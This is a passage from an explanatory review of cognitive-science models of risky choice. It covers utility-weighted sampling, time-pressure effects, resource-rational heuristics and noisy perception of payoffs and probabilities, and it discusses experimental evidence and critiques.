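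Lieder and colleagues derived the sampling rule that minimises the variance. They ignored bias because its square shrinks much faster than the variance as the number of samples grows. The exact rule weights each outcome by how far its utility difference lies from the average difference. Since that average is what the person is trying to estimate, the researchers replaced it with zero or with the average of similar past experiences.

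That last step works only with enough samples. In the example above, the typical (root-mean-square) error with twenty samples is about $0.60 under the rule and $2.20 with fair sampling. With five samples it is about $17.50 under the rule and $4.50 with fair sampling, because under the rule all five imagined outcomes are wins one time in 32, and the estimate then jumps to $99. The rule can still improve decisions when samples are few, as it does for the $99 gamble, because a person needs to know only which option is better, not by how much. But the proof that the rule gives the most accurate estimates does not cover people who imagine two or three outcomes.

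### The fourfold pattern and other choices

Imagining extreme outcomes too often does not by itself produce the fourfold pattern. When a person chooses between a probability p of winning x and a sure payment of px, how often they imagine each outcome of the gamble depends on its probability multiplied by its difference from px. This product is p × (1 − p)x for winning and (1 − p) × px for not winning. The two are always equal, so the person imagines winning half the time, whatever the odds, and has no preference between the options.

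Lieder and colleagues therefore also assume that the brain represents value imprecisely. They divide each payoff by the range of payoffs on offer and add random error with a standard deviation of 0.17. With a 1% chance of $100, not winning is worse than the sure $1 by 0.01 on this scale, so the error makes not winning look better 48% of the time. Winning is better than the sure $1 by 0.99, and the error almost never reverses that. Some of the times the person imagines not winning therefore count in favour of the gamble, and the person becomes risk seeking. With a 99% chance of $100, winning is barely better than the sure $99, so some imagined wins count against the gamble and the person becomes risk averse. Both tendencies reverse when the payoffs are losses. The model produces this pattern only if it includes both the selective imagination and the imprecision.

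Lieder and colleagues tested the model on other choices using data from a public contest in predicting risky choices. They estimated from one set of problems that people draw ten samples and choose at random 7% of the time. They then predicted how often people would take the riskier option in 60 new problems.

| Model | Majority choice predicted correctly | Mean squared error of predicted shares |
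|---|---|---|
| Utility-weighted sampling | 87% | 0.027 |
| Prospect theory | 93% | 0.084 |
| Priority heuristic | 81% | 0.144 |
| Prospect theory with random error | not reported | 0.012 |

Utility-weighted sampling predicted the shares of people taking the risk better than plain prospect theory did, but less than half as accurately as a version of prospect theory that allows for random error. The sampling model's predictions were also too close to 50%. In problems where most people took the risk, an average of 79% did so, but the model predicted 66%.

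With the same estimates, the model predicts the right direction for the Allais paradox but only a very weak effect. In one version, people choose between a sure $2,400 and a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing, and the model predicts that 56% will take the sure amount. When the experimenter removes a 66% chance of $2,400 from both options, the model predicts that 50.4% will prefer the 33% chance of $2,500. It fails to predict some common-ratio effects, which Lieder and colleagues attribute to a distortion of probabilities that does not depend on the size of the payoffs. This is a serious gap, since the common-ratio effect is one of the main reasons for doubting expected utility.

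The model does better with preference reversals, in which people set a higher price on the riskier of two gambles and then choose the safer one. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported this in 1971. Lieder and colleagues simulated it with an 80% chance of $1 and a 40% chance of $2. When setting a price, a person compares each gamble's prize with getting nothing, so the $2 stands out. When choosing, the person compares the gambles with each other, so the case where the safer gamble wins and the riskier one loses also stands out. The simulated people priced the riskier gamble higher 67% of the time but chose it only about half the time.

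### Evidence from memory

If people think about outcomes in proportion to their importance, extreme events should come to mind too easily. Lieder and colleagues asked 100 people online to estimate how many American adults had experienced various events in 2015, and to rate how extreme each event was. They excluded 22 people who failed attention checks. Across 37 events, the more extreme people rated an event, the more they tended to overestimate its frequency, with a rank correlation of 0.46. They overestimated the frequency of murder more than a hundredfold, but their estimates for headaches were about right. However, most of the extreme events were also rare, and people tend to overestimate the frequency of rare events in general.

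A 2014 experiment by Christopher Madan, Elliot Ludvig and Marcia Spetch distinguishes between the two explanations. Participants repeatedly chose between doors and learned each door's outcomes from experience. One door always gave 20 points, while another gave 40 points or nothing, equally often. Two more doors worked the same way with losses. Although the extreme and neutral outcomes were equally common, participants more often recalled the extreme ones first and overestimated how often they had occurred.

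Participants also took more risks for gains than for losses. In the final round, they chose the risky door 45% of the time for gains and 35% of the time for losses. People usually do the opposite when they read about such gambles. Prospect theory cannot explain the difference by probability weighting alone, because it weights a 50% chance of a gain the same however large the gain is. Utility-weighted sampling predicts the difference, because 40 and −40 are the outcomes furthest from the session average.

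This is the best evidence that importance affects which outcomes people think of when they choose, but it does not establish that the size of this effect is optimal. The number of samples that fitted the data ranged from one to ten across the experiments, and nobody had measured how long it takes to imagine an outcome. If it takes very little time, a resource-rational person would imagine many more outcomes and be less biased towards remembering extreme ones. Lieder and colleagues accept this, and conclude only that the biases could be resource-rational in principle.

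### Choosing in a hurry

Because the proof behind utility-weighted sampling assumes many samples, Nobandegani, da Silva Castanheira and colleagues (2018), in *Over-representation of Extreme Events in Decision-Making*, derived a rule for people who have time for only a few. In their model, sample-based expected utility, a person who expects to draw s samples imagines outcomes according to

q(o) ∝ p(o) × |Δu(o)| × √(1 + 1/(|Δu(o)|√s)).

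When s is large, the square root is close to 1 and the rule barely changes. When s is small, the square root is larger for outcomes that make little difference, so a person in a hurry imagines ordinary outcomes relatively more often. The model takes its utilities from a value function like prospect theory's and adds no random error to them.

A person who follows this rule must again correct for imagining some outcomes too often. After the correction, an outcome with a large utility difference counts for slightly more than one with a small difference. Someone who imagines one win and one loss therefore goes by the more extreme of the two. For a long shot this is the prize, and for a likely gain it is the chance of getting nothing. Someone who imagines only one outcome never has to weigh a win against a loss. The formula gives these chances of taking the gamble:

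| Choice | One sample | Two samples |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance to win $100, or $10 for sure | 39% | 63% |
| 90% chance to win $100, or $90 for sure | 48% | 23% |
| 10% chance to lose $100, or lose $10 for sure | 54% | 29% |
| 90% chance to lose $100, or lose $90 for sure | 50% | 75% |

With two samples, people show the fourfold pattern. With one, they tend to avoid risk for gains and are neutral or slightly risk-seeking for losses. Psychologists call this difference between gains and losses a framing effect. The model therefore makes the surprising prediction that extra time to think replaces one departure from expected value with another.

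da Silva Castanheira, Nobandegani and Otto (2019), in *Sample-based Variant of Expected Utility Explains Effects of Time Pressure*, tested this online. Participants made 120 choices between a sure amount and a gamble, half of them about gains and half about losses. The chance of the gamble's payoff was either 10% or less, or 90% or more. In most questions the two options had the same expected value. People had either 1.5 or 5 seconds to think, followed by one second to respond.

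With 5 seconds, participants showed the fourfold pattern, while with 1.5 seconds they showed a marked framing effect and paid less attention to the probabilities. They still got 91% of the questions right when one option was far better, so they were not just guessing. People who were quicker at a separate digit-symbol matching test also showed more of the fourfold pattern, as the model predicts if they can imagine more outcomes in the same time.

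The support is modest. The researchers excluded 28 of their 100 participants, mostly for errors on the easy questions, and the fourfold pattern in the 5-second condition was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). An earlier study by Lisa Guo, Jennifer Trueblood and Adele Diederich also found a stronger framing effect under time pressure, but no fourfold pattern when people had more time. The framing effect also has a simpler possible explanation. People with 1.5 seconds may take in whether they stand to gain or lose but not the probability, which would produce the effect without anyone imagining outcomes.

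Nobandegani, da Silva Castanheira and colleagues, in *Decoy Effect and Violation of Betweenness in Risky Decision Making*, extended the model to Prelec's finding about $20,000 and $30,000 prizes. With four samples, simulated people preferred a 34% chance of $20,000 to a 17% chance of $30,000. They also preferred a gamble with a 32% chance of $20,000 and a 1% chance of $30,000 to the 34% chance of $20,000. This violates expected utility, under which a mixture of two options can't be better than both, because the 32% and 1% gamble is a mixture of the other two options, made up almost entirely of the 34% chance.

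The same article covers the decoy effect, in which adding an inferior option makes a similar but better one more popular. For example, more people choose an 80% chance of €20 over a 20% chance of €80 when the experimenter also offers a decoy, a 70% chance of €20. To reproduce this effect, Nobandegani and colleagues assumed that 98% of the time, people begin by comparing the 20% chance of €80 with the decoy. They proved that if people compare options in pairs, starting with any other pair cannot produce the effect. But they did not observe the order in which people compared the options.

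One formula helps explain an impressive range of results, but part of the explanation comes from the curved value function, which by itself favours caution for gains and risk for losses. Nobandegani and colleagues also needed a different curve to explain why people take a sure $1 million over a 10% chance of $10 million but gamble when the sums are small.

### Deciding what to look at

Researchers cannot observe people imagining outcomes, so they can only infer how many samples a person drew and how much time and effort each one took. Krueger, Callaway and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice*, avoided this problem by making people pay for information. The final version of their article was published as *Identifying Resource-Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* (2024).

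They used a version of Mouselab, the program that hides payoffs behind boxes. Participants chose one of six gambles. A draw from a bin of coloured balls would produce one of four outcomes, and each gamble paid a different amount for each outcome. Participants could see the four probabilities but had to spend a fixed number of points to reveal each of the 24 payoffs.

Deciding in this task is itself a series of decisions. At every step the person either reveals another payoff or stops and takes the gamble that looks best. Mathematicians call such a problem a Markov decision process, which means that the best next step depends only on the present situation and not on how the person reached it. Here the situation is what the person currently knows. For each gamble, that is an expected value, with the average payoff standing in for anything still hidden, and a measure of how uncertain that value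 is. If λ is the price of a click and T the number of clicks, the optimal strategy maximises

E[expected value of the best-looking gamble on stopping − λ × T].

This is the definition of resource rationality with a known price for each operation.

The following example shows how shortcuts can follow from the formula. Suppose that payoffs average zero, with a standard deviation of 75 points, and that one outcome has an 85% chance. Before the person sees any payoffs, all six gambles look equally good. Revealing one gamble's payoff for the likely outcome is worth about 25 points, because the person can take that gamble if the payoff is good and another if it is bad. Revealing a payoff for an outcome with a 5% chance is worth only 1.5 points. If each click deducts 2 points, it makes sense to check the likely outcome and ignore the unlikely one.

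If the first click reveals a payoff of 100, that gamble's expected value rises to 85. Looking at a second gamble's payoff for the likely outcome is then worth only about 2.7 points, because that payoff would have to be above 100 to change the choice. The person should look if a click costs 2 points, but if it costs 4, they should stop searching and take the first gamble, which is what Simon called satisficing.

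These sums cover only the next click, whereas a full solution also has to count what each click makes it possible to learn later. Krueger and colleagues used a machine-learning method to approximate the full solution in 50 environments, which differed in the size of the payoffs, the spread of the probabilities and the cost of a click. They then grouped the resulting click sequences and found four strategies.

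| Strategy | What the person looks at | Conditions that favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted additive | nearly every payoff | clicks are free |
| Take-the-best | all six payoffs for the likeliest outcome | one outcome is much likelier than the rest |
| SAT-TTB | payoffs for the likeliest outcome, until one is good enough | clicks are expensive and stakes are low |
| SAT-TTB+ | payoffs for the likeliest outcome, then some for the next likeliest | stakes are higher or the outcomes are about equally likely |

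Psychologists already knew of weighted additive and take-the-best. Weighted additive is expected-value maximisation, so the classical rule is the best strategy in this task when information is free. SAT-TTB combines satisficing with take-the-best. Lieder, Krueger and Griffiths (2017), in *An automatic method for discovering rational heuristics for risky choice*, had derived it earlier and found that 200 participants used it in about a tenth of their choices. Clicks were free in that experiment, and the researchers had to estimate the mental effort of a click from the participants' own behaviour, so charging a fee was a stricter test.

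### How close people came

Krueger and colleagues gave the task to 2,368 people online, about 47 in each environment. The participants used the same four strategies and sometimes chose at random without looking at anything.

Participants mostly changed strategy when the optimal solution changed. When the stakes rose, they used SAT-TTB less and SAT-TTB+ more. When one outcome became much likelier than the rest, they used take-the-best more. As the cost of a click rose from 1 point to 8, they switched from the more thorough strategies to SAT-TTB. The main exceptions came when it would have been better to look at more of the information. When all four outcomes were about equally likely, many people chose at random instead of using SAT-TTB+. When clicks were free, they often used SAT-TTB+, although the optimal solution was usually to look at nearly everything.

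Participants made 3.8 fewer clicks than the optimal solution on average and earned only 57% as many points. A person who chose at random would earn nothing on average, because the payoffs averaged zero, so people did a little better than halfway between guessing and the optimum. Krueger and colleagues divided the shortfall into four parts:

- 63% came from using the wrong strategy for the problem, and more than half of this came from choosing at random when it would have paid to look.
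- 23% might reflect costs that the fee left out, such as the effort of moving the mouse and taking in the numbers.
- 7% came from carrying out the right strategy badly.
- 7% came from failing to pick the best gamble given the payoffs already revealed.

The published abstract concludes that people "generally make good use of their limited cognitive resources", which is a generous description of a score of 57%. The experiment supports a narrower claim, that people have good shortcuts and adjust them in the right direction when conditions change. Some of the random choices may also have been sensible for people who wanted to finish quickly, since the fee for a click did not include the value of their time. But if researchers could freely add factors like this after seeing the results, almost any behaviour would count as optimal.

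### Is finding the best shortcut too hard?

Critics object that resource rationality replaces a hard problem with a harder one. A person who cannot work out which gamble is best can hardly work out which of all possible strategies best balances accuracy and effort. In Krueger and colleagues' task, a person may have revealed any of 2²⁴ (nearly 17 million) combinations of payoffs, and the best next click also depends on the numbers revealed. Even the computer only approximated the solution, by testing 500 candidate strategies for each environment on 10,000 simulated decisions each. A search like this would take a person far more effort than the few clicks it might save.

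Krueger and colleagues accept that the problem is intractable, meaning that no feasible amount of computation solves it exactly in general, and that people almost certainly do not reach the optimum. Like Lieder and Griffiths, they reply that people already have heuristics from evolution and learning. The effort of finding a good one is spread over all the decisions in which a person uses it. A child can learn to look first at the most likely outcome without comparing this habit with 17 million alternatives.

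This reply depends on a learning process that could produce good strategies, and several researchers have proposed one. In the version of utility-weighted sampling that learns from experience, outcomes leave stronger memories the more they differ from what the person expected. If people later recall outcomes in proportion to the strength of these memories, they think of extreme ones more often, in roughly the proportions that the sampling rule requires, without having to calculate those proportions or know the rule. Lieder and colleagues found that this process also reproduced the way people in the door experiments gradually took more risks for gains and fewer for losses.

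Chen (2022), in *Understanding Human Choices as Computationally Rational Processes*, trained artificial neural networks on many risky choices and rewarded them for good results. The networks, which had limits on their processing and were not programmed to use all the information, learned strategies that produced the fourfold pattern and effects like those of a decoy. *Heuristics from bounded meta-learned inference* (2022) describes an algorithm that also acquires its strategies by adapting to an environment. Simulations like these show that trial and error can lead to human-like biases without anyone working out the best strategy, but they do not show that people learned their strategies this way.

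The replies from learning and evolution therefore only partly answer the objection. They explain how people could have good shortcuts, but neither process guarantees the best one. Natural selection favours whatever works better than the available alternatives, and people learn slowly when feedback is rare or misleading. Researchers can still use the optimal strategy as a standard for measuring how well people do, just as they can use a chess program to measure the quality of a human move. But they have to test separately in each task whether people actually follow that strategy or come close to it.

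## Can imprecise perception of numbers produce risk aversion and probability weighting?

A person may look at every payoff and still have only a rough sense of how much each one is. Researchers call this imprecision cognitive noise. Utility-weighted sampling produced the fourfold pattern only with a little of this noise, and in other models it is the main cause of people's attitudes to risk. Noise makes choices inconsistent, because the same $20 seems larger on one occasion than on another. It can also shift choices in one direction, so that someone who wants only the highest expected value, and makes the best possible use of imprecise impressions, can look risk averse.

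### A rough sense of quantity

When people see a cloud of dots too briefly to count them, their estimates vary, and the spread grows in proportion to the number of dots. Telling 10 dots from 12 is therefore about as hard as telling 50 from 60. People would show this pattern if they placed quantities on a logarithmic scale, where equal ratios are equal distances apart, and made errors of the same size everywhere on it.

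Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, propose that people judge gambles using a rough sense of quantity, even when the payoffs are written as digits. People take longer to say which of two written numbers is larger when the numbers are close together. When they estimate the prices of products, the spread of their answers grows in proportion to the price. On this account, a person can read "$34.13" correctly and still have only a vague sense of how it compares with a 58% chance of $70. Khaw and colleagues do not expect anyone to prefer a sure $20 to a sure $22, because that choice only requires knowing that 22 is larger than 20.

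### How noise leads to caution

Suppose that a person chooses between a sure amount C and a gamble that pays X with probability p and otherwise nothing. In the model, each amount first produces an impression on a logarithmic scale:

r_X = log X + error, and r_C = log C + error.

The two errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of ν.

The person then combines each impression with what they know about payoffs in general. The model assumes that the logarithms of payoffs follow a normal distribution around log M, where M is a typical payoff, with a standard deviation of σ. Bayes' rule gives the best estimate of X as

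k × M^(1−β) × e^(β × r_X), where β = σ² / (σ² + ν²).

The constant k is the same for both amounts. If the error is zero, the estimate is k × M × (X/M)^β. β is close to 1 when the person's impressions are precise, and the person then relies on them almost completely. It is close to 0 when the impressions are very noisy, and every amount then seems close to the typical payoff.

Finally, the person takes the gamble if p times the estimate of X is greater than the estimate of C. Both k and M cancel, which leaves the condition

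r_X − r_C > (1/β) × log(1/p).

The left-hand side averages log(X/C), so the person takes the gamble exactly half the time when

X/C = (1/p)^(1/β).

Without noise, β is 1 and the person is indifferent when the expected values are equal. When the noise is half as large as the spread of payoffs, β is 0.8, and a prize with p = 0.5 has to be 2.38 times the sure amount, rather than twice, for the person to be indifferent.

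For example, if the typical payoff is $10 and we leave out the constant k, a sure $10 seems like $10, but a prize of $20 seems like only 10 × 2^0.8 = $17.40. A 50% chance of that prize therefore seems worth $8.70, so the person usually takes the sure $10. A prize of $23.80 seems like $20, which makes the two options look equally good.

A person who knew about this shrinkage would lose money on average by undoing it. Large payoffs are rarer than typical ones, so when an amount feels like $20, the person is more likely to have overestimated a smaller amount than underestimated a larger one. Dan Schley and Ellen Peters suggested in 2014 that people perceive amounts on a compressed scale without noise. Khaw and colleagues object that people could correct for a fixed distortion like that, so it does not explain why caution persists.

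This model avoids Rabin's paradox because the required ratio of the risky prize to the sure amount does not depend on the size of the stakes. A person who needs an even chance of $2.38 to give up a sure $1 also needs an even chance of $238 to give up a sure $100. The model does not need a steeply curved utility of wealth to produce this pattern. A modest amount of noise is enough to explain why one participant in Mosteller and Nogee's 1951 experiment was indifferent between a sure five cents and an even chance of about 10.7 cents, about 7% more than a fair bet would pay.

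For losses, the same shrinkage makes people risk seeking, because a large possible loss seems smaller than it is. The model also explains one of Kahneman and Tversky's framing effects. They asked people to imagine receiving $1,000 and then choosing between another $500 for sure and an even chance of another $1,000. Most took the sure amount. Other people imagined receiving $2,000 and then choosing between losing $500 for sure and an even chance of losing $1,000. Most of them gambled, although the final amounts were the same in both questions. Someone who forms a separate rough impression of each stated amount will underestimate the $1,000 at stake in both gambles, which makes it less attractive as a gain and less worrying as a loss. To explain loss aversion, the model needs the further assumption that people expect gains and losses to be distributed differently.

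### The Columbia experiment

Khaw and colleagues tested the model on 20 Columbia University students, who each made several hundred choices between a sure amount and a 58% chance of a prize. The sure amounts ranged from $5.55 to $31.40, and the prizes were between one and four times as large. The researchers used awkward numbers to discourage exact arithmetic. They repeated each choice several times, in random order, to measure how often a student took each gamble.

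The frequency depended almost entirely on the ratio of the prize to the sure amount, as the model predicts. For all but one student, a single curve explained the data better than separate curves for each sure amount, after a penalty for the extra parameters. The match was worst for the $31.40 choices. Charles Holt and Susan Laury found in 2002 that people became more risk averse when real stakes rose to hundreds of dollars, so more than the ratio may matter for larger sums. *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (2022), a later paper by the same researchers who proposed the model, extends it to cover how risk attitudes change with the size of the stakes. They argue that stakes should matter more when people put a price on a gamble than when they choose between two options.

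The model also predicted the students' choices better than versions of expected utility in which people apply a nonlinear utility function to each gain and make random errors. This is weaker evidence for noisy perception than it appears, because prospect theory's value function, x^0.88, produces the same kind of indifference point, (1/p)^(1/0.88). If people with that value function made errors proportional to the payoffs, their choices would follow the same curves as in the noise model. The good fit is therefore evidence about the form of people's errors, but not about why they are cautious.

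In expected utility and prospect theory, separate parameters govern errors and caution, so people who choose more erratically need not be more cautious. In the noise model, ν controls both. With σ = 0.35, a value that Khaw and colleagues use to illustrate their results, raising ν from 0.1 to 0.3 makes choices more random and raises the required prize from 1.80 to 2.57 times the sure amount. (At a 58% chance of winning, the two options have equal expected value when the prize is 1.72 times the sure amount.) Among the 19 students whose choices roughly fitted a single curve, those who chose more randomly tended to be more risk averse. But the sample was small, and the researchers estimated randomness and caution from the same choices, so errors in one estimate could affect the other.

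### Changing the range of payoffs

Experimenters can avoid this problem by varying the noise and observing how choices change. One way relies on efficient coding, the idea that the brain can make only a limited number of distinctions and uses them where they are most useful. People should then perceive common values more precisely than rare ones.

Frydman and Jin (2020), in *Efficient Coding and Risky Choice*, had 150 students each make 600 choices between a sure amount and an even chance of a prize. In the narrow condition, prizes ranged from $16 to $24 and sure amounts from $8 to $12. In the wide condition, prizes ranged from $8 to $32 and sure amounts from $4 to $16. The averages were the same in both conditions, and every student completed both in random order. Thirty of the choices appeared in both, so the researchers could compare answers to identical questions.

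The students were more sensitive to the payoffs in the narrow condition, where an extra dollar on the sure amount raised the chance of choosing it by 18.6 percentage points, compared with 13.7 in the wide condition. They also decided faster, in 1.97 seconds instead of 2.20. The narrow condition gave them more practice with payoffs in the narrow range, but practice does not easily explain why students who moved from the narrow condition to the wide one became less sensitive, even though they were answering the 30 shared questions for the second time. The change in sensitivity was weaker among students who did the conditions in the opposite order.

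In a second experiment, Frydman and Jin kept the range of prizes the same but varied how often large ones appeared. If people perceive familiar amounts more precisely, they should underestimate large prizes less after seeing many of them, and so gamble more. The published version, *Efficient Coding and Risky Choice* (2022), reports that people did gamble more when large prizes were common.

These experiments show that recent experience affects people's willingness to take risks, which is difficult to explain with a fixed utility function. They do not establish that efficient coding is the reason, because decision by sampling, a theory Neil Stewart, Nick Chater and Gordon Brown proposed in 2006, also predicts greater sensitivity when the range is narrow. In this theory, people compare an amount with others they remember. Walasek and Stewart later applied it to loss aversion. A separate task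 supports the perceptual explanation more directly. When students only had to say whether a number was above or below a reference number, they were quicker and more accurate with numbers they had seen often. Frydman and Jin estimated each student's noise separately from this task and from the gambles, and the two estimates had a rank correlation of 0.30.

Experimenters have also tried to increase noise by giving people something to remember while they choose. Several studies found that this makes people more risk averse, as the noise model predicts. But Sebastian Olschewski, Jörg Rieskamp and Benjamin Scheibehenne found in 2018 that it made choices more random without reliably increasing risk aversion. Khaw and colleagues reply that that study's measure of risk aversion assumes a kind of random error that did not fit their own data.

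### Measuring noise outside the gambles

In *Individual risk attitudes arise from noise in neurocognitive magnitude representations*, Barretto-García and colleagues (2023) measured people's number sense in a task without risk. Participants lay in a brain scanner and judged which of two clouds contained more coins. Later they chose between sure amounts and gambles, with the payoffs shown either as coins or as numerals.

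People who compared the clouds less precisely were more risk averse in the later choices, with correlations of roughly 0.3. They were also more risk averse when the payoffs appeared as coins, which are harder to judge than numerals. Some areas of the parietal cortex respond most strongly to particular quantities. In the scans, people whose activity there distinguished quantities less precisely tended to be more risk averse, though this link was weak when the payoffs were numerals. So number sense seems to explain part of the difference in risk aversion between people, but not most of it.

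People with a poor sense of number may differ from others in many ways, so comparisons between people can mislead. De Hollander, Grueschow and colleagues (2026) therefore varied how noisily each person perceived the payoffs in *Rapid changes in risk attitudes originate from Bayesian inference*. Thirty participants chose between a sure amount of Swiss francs and a 55% chance of a larger amount. The options appeared one after the other, so participants had to remember the first. Their memory of that amount should become less precise and shift further towards the typical payoff.

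To see what this predicts, suppose the typical payoff is 20 francs and β is 0.6 for a remembered amount and 0.9 for one on the screen. For a choice between a sure 5 francs and a 55% chance of 8 francs, the estimates without the constants are as follows.

| Which option comes first | How 8 francs seems | 55% of that | How 5 francs seems | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gamble | 11.5 | 6.3 | 5.7 | the gamble |
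| The sure amount | 8.8 | 4.8 | 8.7 | the sure amount |

Both amounts are below 20, so shrinkage makes them seem larger, and it affects the remembered one more. When the amounts are well above 20, the remembered option becomes less attractive instead.

Participants behaved in this way. When the gamble came first, they chose on average like a risk-neutral person who believed the chance of winning was 58% at the lowest stakes and 37% at the highest. The uncertainty around the 58% includes the actual chance of 55%, so participants may not have been risk seeking on average, but the effect of order was clear at every level of stakes. De Hollander and colleagues used clouds of coins in the scanner and found the same pattern when another 58 people saw numerals.

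On choices where the brain signal for the first payoff was less precise, participants also chose less consistently and moved slightly further from neutrality, by 18.5 percentage points instead of 16.7. The effect of order is better evidence, because neither a taste for risk nor a simple preference for whichever option comes first would reverse with the size of the stakes.

### From payoffs to probabilities

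Imprecise perception of payoffs alone cannot explain why people tend to be risk seeking for unlikely gains. With β = 0.8, a person would accept a 1% chance of a prize only if the prize were more than 316 times the stake, although 100 times would make the bet fair. Khaw and colleagues therefore suggest that people perceive probabilities imprecisely as well.

In their extension, people form a noisy impression of the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and shrink it towards what they expect. When the noise and the spread of probabilities are both small, people choose as if the probability were

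w(p) = a × p^b / (a × p^b + (1 − p)^b).

Here b is below 1 and corresponds to β for payoffs, while a depends on the probabilities people expect. If a = 1 and b = 0.6, a 10% chance counts as 21% and a 90% chance as 79%. Prospect theory uses a similar curve to fit choices, but here the curve comes from making the best use of imprecise information. If this distortion of probabilities is strong enough to outweigh the shrinkage of payoffs, it produces the fourfold pattern.

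The shape of the curve depends on where people perceive probabilities most precisely. Tong, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function*, worked out this dependence in general. They suppose that a probability p produces an impression F(p) plus random error with a standard deviation of s. Precision at p is then

J(p) = (slope of F at p)² / s².

The steeper F is, the easier it is to tell neighbouring probabilities apart. Tong and colleagues proved that, when the errors are small, the average distortion is the sum of three effects:

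- Boundary regression pushes estimates away from 0 and 1. If the true probability is 1%, an estimate has much more room to be too high than too low.
- Likelihood repulsion pushes estimates away from regions of high precision. If people can tell small probabilities apart better than middling ones, an impression of 10% is compatible with a longer stretch of probabilities above 10% than below it, so the best estimate is above 10%.
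- Prior attraction pulls estimates towards the probabilities that people expect to see.

Well away from the boundaries, the first effect disappears and the distortion is approximately

d/dp (1/J) + (1/J) × d/dp (log of the prior).

The prior describes how often a person expects each probability. If a person perceives log odds with s = 0.5 and expects all probabilities equally often, the second term is zero and the first is 0.5 × p(1 − p)(1 − 2p). On average, a 10% chance then seems like 13.6%, a 50% chance still seems like 50%, and a 90% chance seems like 86.4%.

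Tong and colleagues argue that the usual probability weighting curve requires precision to be U-shaped, meaning highest near 0 and 1. Boundary regression is strongest at 0 and 1, but the curve has no distortion there because people treat impossible events as impossible and certain events as certain. Likelihood repulsion must therefore produce most of the curve, and it gives the right shape only if precision is U-shaped.

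### Four accounts of the weighting curve

Earlier researchers had proposed parts of this explanation. Hang Zhang, Xiangjuan Ren and Laurence Maloney's bounded log-odds model assumes that people convert probabilities to log odds, cut off the extremes and shrink the result towards a single anchor. Others attribute the probability weighting curve mainly to boundary regression. In *On the Source and Instability of Probability Weighting*, Frydman and Jin (2023) use efficient coding to show that the curve follows if people expect extreme probabilities more often than intermediate ones.

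These accounts predict different results if people see many probabilities near two values, such as 30% and 70%, and few in between.

| Account | Where precision is highest | Predicted estimates near the two common values |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded log-odds | near 0 and 1 | pulled towards a single anchor |
| Boundary regression | the same everywhere | pulled towards both values |
| Efficient coding | at the values people expect most | pushed away from both values |
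| Tong and colleagues | near 0 and 1 | pulled towards both values |

Tong and colleagues first compared models on three existing data sets. In these, 86 people estimated the percentage of dots that were a certain colour, 75 people priced gambles, and 153 people made 187,150 choices between gambles. The version that estimated both precision and expectations from the data fitted best in all three, despite a heavy penalty for its flexibility. Estimated precision was always highest near 0 and 1, forming a U. But in the dot task, a version with a fixed log-odds scale and flexible expectations fitted about as well, so the exact shape of the U is uncertain. For the gambles, the researchers kept prospect theory's curved value function for payoffs, so the results support an explanation of probability weighting but do not test whether noise explains all of risky choice.

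In a later version of the experiment, 26 people estimated percentages of dots, and the percentages shown clustered around two values, one below 50% and one above. Estimates moved towards both values, which counts against the bounded log-odds and efficient-coding accounts. The estimated precision was still U-shaped, so people seem to have changed their expectations within one session without changing how precisely they perceived different probabilities.

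It is unclear whether this result carries over to gambles. When estimates move towards a common value, people distinguish less sharply between the values around it. For instance, 28% and 32% might seem like 29% and 31%. Frydman and Jin also changed people's expectations, but they measured how people valued gambles. The valuations were more sensitive to the probabilities people expected most, as efficient coding predicts. Perhaps people treat a stated probability differently from a cloud of dots, but the two groups would need to test their theories on the same task to find out.

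In 2021, Keno Juechems and colleagues assumed that every decision contains some noise that a person cannot remove, and asked which value and probability curves would then earn a person the most. The best curves were distorted in roughly the way that people's seem to be, because a distortion can exaggerate the differences that matter most and so protect them from noise. In two experiments, they changed the conditions that determine the best distortion, and people's choices changed accordingly. This mechanism differs from shrinkage because the distortion prevents errors instead of resulting from an estimate based on noisy information. Choices alone may not distinguish the two mechanisms.

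### Asking people how sure they are

If noise flattens people's responses to probability, the flattening should be greatest when people find a decision difficult. To test this, Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, asked participants to state a certainty equivalent for a gamble and then the percentage chance that its true value to them was within a one-dollar window around their answer. Someone who says 70% has a cognitive uncertainty of 30%, which measures doubt about their own valuation rather than about whether the gamble will pay.

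More than 3,000 people took part in the online experiments, and they reported some uncertainty in over 80% of decisions about gambles. People who were unsure about one gamble tended to be unsure about others, with a correlation of about 0.7. Uncertain people also gave more variable answers when they saw the same problem again, so reported uncertainty seems to capture actual noise, at least in part.

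People who were more uncertain responded much less to differences in probability, so they showed more of the fourfold pattern. When people reported no uncertainty, the median answer showed almost no probability weighting. Responses became less sensitive to probability with each higher quarter of the uncertainty scale.

Enke and Graeber explain this with a model in which people move an answer they are unsure of towards an intermediate one. Someone who puts 70% weight on their own calculation and 30% on a default of 50% will treat a 10% chance as 22% and a 90% chance as 78%. Outside gambling, uncertain people also gave answers closer to 50:50 when they updated a belief using new evidence or forecast inflation and the stock market.

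The researchers then made the problems harder by writing some probabilities as algebraic expressions and splitting some gambles into several stages. People became more uncertain, and their responses varied less with probability. Prospect theory with a fixed weighting function does not predict this, because the probabilities had not changed.

### Noise or a shortcut?

These results show that difficulty flattens people's responses, but several processes could be responsible. Suppose that 30% of people give up and name a random price between $0 and $25, while everyone else states the expected value. The average price will be $5.50 for a 10% chance of $25 and $19.50 for a 90% chance. These averages look like probability weighting, even though nobody weights probabilities or shrinks an estimate. The median prices, however, would still be $2.50 and $22.50. Random guessing by a minority therefore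 cannot explain flattened medians, though it may exaggerate the effect in averages.

Shortcuts are harder to rule out. A person who finds a gamble confusing might price it at about half the prize. That person would report high uncertainty and respond little to probability, and would do both more often when the problem is complex, as Enke and Graeber found. They accept this possibility and describe people's decisions as noisy or heuristic. They also leave open whether noise itself changes the answers or people answer more cautiously because they know they might be wrong.

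Khaw and colleagues argue against the idea that people either calculate or fall back on a shortcut. They say this would have split their students into two groups, but the students' caution and consistency varied gradually. The argument is not conclusive, because people who used a shortcut for different shares of their choices would also vary gradually. The effect of presentation order is harder to explain with shortcuts, because a rule such as "take the sure amount when in doubt" does not imply that a remembered gamble should look better when the stakes are small and worse when they are large.

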